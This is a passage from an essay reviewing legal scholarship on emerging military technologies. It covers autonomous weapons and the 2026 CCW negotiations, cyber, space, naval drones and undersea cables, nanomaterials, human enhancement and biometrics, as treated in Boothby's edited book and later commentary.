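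The ICRC's last limit is much stricter than Boothby's test. Under his test, a reviewer might let the tank-hunting drone operate over a town if a supervisor had a clear view and enough time to stop it. The ICRC would keep the drone out of the town however good the supervisor was.

Boothby and the ICRC also disagree about existing law. Boothby holds that someone or something must be able to carry out the duties of targeting law, so in principle a capable enough machine could. The ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which gives the ICRC some support but doesn't quite settle the matter, because a commander who sends a machine with an excellent record could claim to have decided on the attack and merely chosen a good tool for it.

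States have banned weapons before armies put them into wide use. The ICRC points to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as an example. Blinding lasers were easier to ban, though, because they were a narrow class of weapon with modest military value. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and several armies think they will lose without it.

### Changing the general rules, or objecting to obedient machines

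Besides adopting a treaty on particular weapons, states could change the law of armed conflict itself. Martin (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* that this change is needed because states are unlikely to prohibit autonomous weapons before armies field them, and the weapons may not comply with the present rules in some settings. His main example is proportionality, which requires complex judgement about a particular situation and which he expects machines to struggle to apply reliably.

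Boothby could answer that existing law already covers this, since an army may not leave the assessment to a machine that can't make it. But the law doesn't say how sure a commander must be that the machine will judge correctly. In 2026 Boothby suggested that states set thresholds of trustworthiness, which would address this gap through testing instead of new treaty rules. Governments could also use a rewrite of the general rules to weaken them, a risk that a treaty on one weapon doesn't carry.

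Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than soldiers do. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky think that people's ability to hold back when they could lawfully kill is central to how the law regulates war. George Orwell, for example, described holding his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier within range was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands.

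This reverses Boothby's point on page 160, because a machine that feels no anger also feels no pity. Testing only whether the machine obeys the law will not reveal what is lost without pity. An army could program in more restraint than the law requires, for example by having the weapon ignore soldiers who are running away, but someone would have to think of the case in advance.

The importance of the objection that machines cannot show mercy depends on the target. Mercy is irrelevant when the target is an incoming missile, and a human artillery crew firing at a map reference twenty kilometres away can't see anyone to spare either. The objection therefore gives good support to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but little to a ban on all autonomous weapons.

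### Wood's defence

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood replies to critics who say that autonomous weapons can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. He thinks they demand more than the law requires. In a war between regular armies, much of distinction consists of recognising objects such as tanks and bunkers, which machines can do. An anti-tank weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, which makes it wrong to use near a building site but does not make the weapon itself unlawful.

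Critics also say that a machine can't recognise surrender, because it would have to read a soldier's intentions. Wood answers that the law protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering must make it clear. Soldiers do this by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, and software can detect both. The wounded are harder to recognise, but the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in a trench may see that an enemy is helpless when a helicopter crew can't, and the law does not hold the crew to the infantryman's standard.

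Wood is convincing on tanks and on surrender in the open. His point about information is more troubling, because people choose these machines' sensors, so a state could buy a weapon with poor sensors and then plead that it detected nothing. The duty to consider civilian harm when choosing weapons limits this, but it protects wounded soldiers less. Wood treats wars against fighters without uniforms as a separate problem, and many recent wars are of that kind. His argument also does little to resolve the problem Martin raises about proportionality.

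### The talks in Geneva

In 2019 Boothby wrote that politics would determine whether states fill the gaps in international law. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 their expert group agreed on a set of "elements" for a future instrument. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, describes them. Under them, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, be able to switch them off where feasible, and guard against automation bias. The elements also state that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Boothby had recommended several of these measures in 2018. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles and had failed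 to agree on what to prohibit.

Many states wanted to go further. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

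Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted the group to draft a binding protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could put such a text into effect at once and revise it as technology changed, that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Boothby took a similar position on the last two points in 2018.

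The conference overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text at about 2 a.m. still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as confirming that some countries refused "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

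The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the expert group until 2028 to produce an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The group must also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But Løvold, who favours a treaty, is right that Russia or the United States can still veto a binding result. He thinks states that want one will now have to look outside the CCW.

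When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard for its members, but it probably wouldn't bind the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons. For now the talks remain in the CCW, where the expert group next meets on 1 March 2027.

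## Existing law and the book's other technologies

Autonomous weapons are one of nine technologies in the book. Some law exists for each of the other eight, though states wrote much of it before the technology appeared, and the contributors disagree about how well it fits. When Boothby introduced the 2019 symposium, he went through the fields one by one and treated cyber as a warning. He thought differences between Western states and Russia, China and some others were blocking legal progress on cyber, and he wanted other fields to avoid the same trouble.

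### Cyber operations

No treaty deals specifically with cyber warfare, so states and lawyers argue about how the general rules apply to it. *Cyber Capabilities* (Boothby, 2018) compares two attempts to settle the question.

The Tallinn Manuals are much more detailed. A NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia brought together a group of mostly Western lawyers to write down how existing law governs cyber operations. The first manual (2013) covered war and the use of force, and the second (2017) added peacetime. The experts wrote in a personal capacity and their rules are not binding, but military lawyers can use them. For example, the manuals define a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Using malware to destroy a power station's generators is therefore an attack, and is subject to the rules of distinction and proportionality,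 but using it only to copy the power company's emails is not an attack.

Most of the experts thought that disabling a computer counted as damage if fixing it required replacing parts, but they disagreed about whether it counted if reinstalling the software was enough. Most also thought that data was not an "object", which seems to mean that an army could wipe a country's pension records without attacking a civilian object.

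The UN General Assembly had authorised a separate Group of Governmental Experts, whose members came from a wider range of states, including Russia and China. In its 2013 report, the group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The 2015 report added eleven voluntary norms, such as not intentionally damaging another state's critical infrastructure. It also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, but did not explain how a commander should apply them to malware.

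In 2017 the next group failed to agree on a report. Western members wanted the report to confirm that the law of armed conflict and the right of self-defence applied to cyber operations, along with the rules on countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing). Cuba objected publicly that this would legitimise cyberspace as a theatre of war, and Russia and China reportedly sided with Cuba.

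Russia, China and four Central Asian states proposed their own code of conduct in 2015. It stresses sovereignty and asks states not to use information technology to interfere in each other's internal affairs or undermine their political stability. Western governments feared that it would excuse censorship. The two sides disagree partly about what the danger is, because Russia and China worry about hostile information as well as malicious software.

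Boothby's chapter weighs the two approaches. The Tallinn manuals are far more useful than the UN reports to someone advising on an imminent operation. But the manuals are meant to describe law that binds every state, which is hard to maintain on points that Russia and China reject. The chapter also covers peacetime questions, such as how domestic law balances free speech, privacy and security, and how the EU's data protection rules apply to internet-connected household devices.

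The gap has since narrowed a little. In 2021 a UN expert group accepted that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations during an armed conflict. In July 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on the subject, but there is still no treaty on cyber warfare.

### Outer space

Boothby remarked that space law is less modern and comprehensive than one might expect, given how much life on Earth depends on satellites. De Zwart argues in the chapter *Outer Space* (2018) that the space treaties are no longer an adequate framework and that both military and civilian users need clear rules.

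The space treaties mostly address the fears of the 1960s. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not mention conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Beyond these bans, de Zwart (2019), in *Contested and Fragile*, finds only "operationally opaque" phrases about peaceful purposes and the province of all mankind.

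On 27 March 2019, India shot down one of its own satellites, which it had launched two months earlier. The government said that any debris would fall to Earth within weeks, but the head of NASA complained that the test had thrown some of it higher than the International Space Station. China's destruction of a weather satellite in 2007 had left at least 3,000 trackable pieces. Yet de Zwart concludes that the Indian test broke no existing international law, and that creating debris is antisocial but not illegal. Some space lawyers might dispute this because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to show "due regard" for each other's interests, but that phrase is too vague to have prevented such tests.

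A ban on space weapons would be difficult because it is hard to decide what counts as one. Steer (2019), in *The Intertwining of Commercial and Military Interests During Conflict and Peacetime*, notes that Airbus's harpoon for catching dead satellites could also catch an enemy's live one. A robot that refuels satellites could also disable them. Russia and China have repeatedly proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, but the United States and its allies have rejected it on the grounds that it has no satisfactory definition of a weapon and no means of verification. Those are real defects, but Steer points out that the critics offered no alternative and suspects that they had other political motives.

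An act would be easier to ban than a device. De Zwart cites a German call at the UN for a binding prohibition on deliberately destroying space objects, which would not need to define a weapon. Compliance would also be easier to verify, because other countries can see the debris. In December 2022, a year after Russia blew up one of its own satellites, the General Assembly called on states to forgo destructive anti-satellite missile tests, though its resolution isn't binding.

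Steer also asks whether a commercial satellite that serves both an army and civilian customers becomes a lawful target. Under targeting law it can, as a bridge can once tanks start to cross it. The attacker then has to estimate the harm to everyone else who relies on the satellite, perhaps including hospitals and ships in other countries, and add the danger from debris. Existing law requires the right assessment, but a commander may have no good way to make it. In June 2026 Yali Shani was still asking on the Leiden Law Blog when a commercial network such as Starlink becomes a legitimate target.

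Boothby had some hope that the Woomera Manual would escape the controversy that surrounds cyber law. The manual, which de Zwart helped edit, is an attempt by a group of experts to set out the existing law on military space operations. Boothby later suggested that its reception might depend on how globally inclusive people thought it was. That was a reasonable worry, since universities in Australia, Britain and the United States led the project. Oxford University Press published the manual in 2024. States can use it to find gaps in the law, but it can't prohibit a test that existing law allows.

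### Ships, cables and nanoparticles

Boothby also calls the law on maritime drones and undersea cables out of date. Heintschel von Heinegg's chapter, *Naval Technologies* (2018), concentrates on these two subjects and sets aside stealth and new missiles, which he thinks fit the existing rules.

The main difficulty with maritime drones is whether they count as warships. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew under military discipline, and a drone has nobody aboard. The status matters because foreign states may not board or seize a warship and, on the traditional view, only warships may attack or capture enemy shipping. A navy could argue that its officers command the drone from shore. The chapter treats the question as unresolved.

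Heintschel von Heinegg finds gaps in the protection of cables in peacetime and in war, and proposes ways to adapt current law. One of the peacetime gaps has since affected a prosecution in Finland. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against officers of the tanker *Eagle S*. Prosecutors said the ship had broken cables by dragging its anchor, but the court found that it had no jurisdiction because the damage happened outside Finnish territorial waters.

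Nanoparticles come under separate commercial and military rules. Leins and Bowman, in *Nanomaterials* (2018), call the two frameworks "institutionally and culturally isolated" and recommend more consistent governance. Boothby is interested in applying the commercial approach to defence because he fears "potentially catastrophic" poisoning of people and the environment. He accepts that armies have always developed weapons in secret, but thinks nanotechnology may call for more openness. He doesn't say how much a defence ministry should disclose, which is probably the point that would meet resistance.

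He also thinks that some new substances need either new law or a clear statement that existing law covers them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, covers chemicals that harm through their "chemical action on life processes". A particle that injures the lungs because of its shape might fall outside that definition, though the general principles of weapons law would still apply. Leins went further in her later doctoral thesis, arguing that nanomaterials require new treaties in some areas, including international environmental law.

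### Incapacitating chemicals, enhancement and brain implants

Police in a hostage siege may want to use a chemical that armies are forbidden to use. This is one case of a wider problem, because no comprehensive treaty covers technologies that impair people without being designed to kill them. Aitken and Nasu (2018), in *Human Degradation Technologies and International Law*, examine weapons law, targeting law and human rights law, and find that each has a different threshold for when it applies. Targeting law, for example, regulates "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence. An army may drop leaflets on civilians because that isn't an attack, but it is less clear whether using a device that makes them dizzy would be one. Boothby places some of these technologies on this "fault-line".

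Such weapons also kill unpredictably, because their effects depend on the victim's age and health. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and well over a hundred hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had planned the rescue badly. The court could apply existing law to how the authorities used the gas, without needing a rule about the gas itself, but it ruled nine years after the siege.

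The two chapters on human enhancement reach different conclusions about new law. Liivoja, in *Human Enhancement Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, reports that Puscas wants stricter regulation, while Harrison Dinniss would first analyse the existing rules. Stricter regulation requires a line between enhancement and medical treatment, and Liivoja doubts that Puscas has found one. Puscas counts anything beyond 20/20 vision as enhancement. But suppose two soldiers, one with poor sight and one with normal sight, have eye surgery and both end up seeing better than normal. It isn't obvious whether the surgeon has enhanced both or only the second.

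An advantage of Harrison Dinniss's approach is that old rules often give at least a starting point. She considers a prisoner of war who goes into withdrawal from performance drugs but does not have to give the captors any medical information. As Liivoja reads her, the captors might then have to send the prisoner home. Liivoja thinks a prisoner who refuses to say what they have taken may have to accept worse treatment. They disagree about how to interpret an existing duty of care, and a new treaty on enhancement might not resolve that. Boothby expects human rights law, especially the right to bodily integrity, to drive the debate over some techniques.

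Brain–computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain signals, put more strain on the existing rules. According to Liivoja, Fidler's chapter argues that present law would apply to them without much difficulty and that a legal review would catch any problems with weapons. Liivoja is less sure about the review. An Article 36 review normally assesses a weapon as a device, but with an interface the soldier's brain becomes part of the weapon, and brains differ. Reviewers might have to test a sample of soldiers, or each soldier separately, and nobody has settled which. Interfaces also raise a problem for criminal law, which normally requires a guilty act as well as a guilty mind, because a thought alone could fire the weapon.

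Fidler treated brain-computer interfaces as a possibility "over the horizon", although Liivoja pointed out that companies were already selling simple ones to consumers. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, calls their integration into military systems "an impending reality". Artificial brains were further off, but Boothby wanted work on the legal and ethical questions to start immediately.

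### Biometrics and "composition"

Chapter 15 considers "convergence", both among the technologies and in the law that governs them. In the symposium, Boothby set out his view of convergence and urged lawyers to consider the technologies together. The book does not always do this. Liivoja could hardly tell Fidler's artificial brains from artificial general intelligence, and thought the book should have compared Fidler's views on autonomy directly with Boothby's instead of leaving them in separate chapters.

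Biometrics is the clearest example of how the technologies connect. In *Biometrics*, Boothby (2018) writes that autonomous weapons will probably use it to target individuals. Civilian authorities use it to control access and identify suspects, and an airline might use it to decide whether a passenger may board. A lawyer who reviews an autonomous weapon that uses biometrics therefore has to understand face recognition too.

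An error rate that an airport might tolerate in face-recognition software would be disastrous in an armed drone. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of different people's faces. At an airport gate, it compares each passenger with their passport photograph, so about one impostor in a thousand would get through. In the drone, it compares everyone it scans with a photograph of one enemy commander. Over a town of 20,000 people, it would produce about twenty false matches and at most one true one.

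The law differs as well. At the airport, data protection law governs why the airline collects the passenger's facial data and how long it keeps the data, and human rights law protects the passenger's privacy. In an attack, the principle of distinction requires the drone's users to treat a person as a civilian if the match is doubtful. Even a correct match isn't enough to make the attack lawful, since the commander may be wounded or trying to surrender. Human rights law still applies in war, but the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in hostilities is arbitrary.

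The law of armed conflict, human rights law, data protection law and the laws on aviation, space and the environment approach their subjects in different ways, so Boothby thinks it overstates matters to say that they are converging. He prefers "composition", in the sense of a mixture of ingredients, though he admits that this may be splitting hairs. The distinction matters in practice because, if the laws were converging, a regulator might expect a standard for airports to suit weapons eventually. On Boothby's view, each use needs its own check against every applicable body of law.

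The word doesn't determine which rule prevails when two conflict. Boothby says in the book's introduction that the law of armed conflict takes precedence during hostilities. This is less helpful when an army records the faces of everyone in a town during an occupation and keeps the records after the war.

### Overlapping rules and politics

Chris Borgen, in *Technology, Synergy, and Regulation* (2019), bases a regulatory strategy on this overlap. Lawyers are bad at predicting technology, and engineers sometimes are too. Borgen recalls a text on rocketry that dismissed landing a used first stage as unrealistic about two years before SpaceX did it. He suggests that lawmakers spend less effort guessing the next invention and more developing overlapping rules, so that at least one will cover it wherever it appears. Privacy law, for example, applies to both drones and hacking without naming either.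 For space, where he thought a new treaty unlikely, the overlapping rules would include national laws, industry best practices and the Woomera Manual.

This works best for rules about a kind of harm, because they stay relevant when the device changes. But much of Borgen's net has only persuasive force, and overlapping rules can share the same gap, as they did with India's test. Leins was more doubtful in *How Can Lawyers Ensure Compliance with Existing Law*. She thought existing law was almost certainly inadequate for technologies that could change who people are, and wanted lawyers to learn how the technologies work and how they will connect.

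Steer worried that commercial interests would make space technology harder to regulate. Firms can help develop ambiguous devices without facing consequences, and they may sell services to states on opposing sides. She also saw some hope in commercial interests, because companies whose satellites need a usable orbit have good reason to oppose weapons that fill it with debris.

Boothby's reply was gloomier, as he feared that states would be reluctant to regulate technologies with both beneficial and weapon uses if a lot of money was involved. He wrote that in an ideal world the most dangerous technologies would be regulated most promptly and fully, but "This is not an ideal world", and political, financial and competitive interests would decide where lawmakers put their effort. The record since then supports him. Russia has asked for new treaties on cyberspace and on weapons in space, and in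 2026 it helped block a commitment to negotiate one on autonomous weapons.
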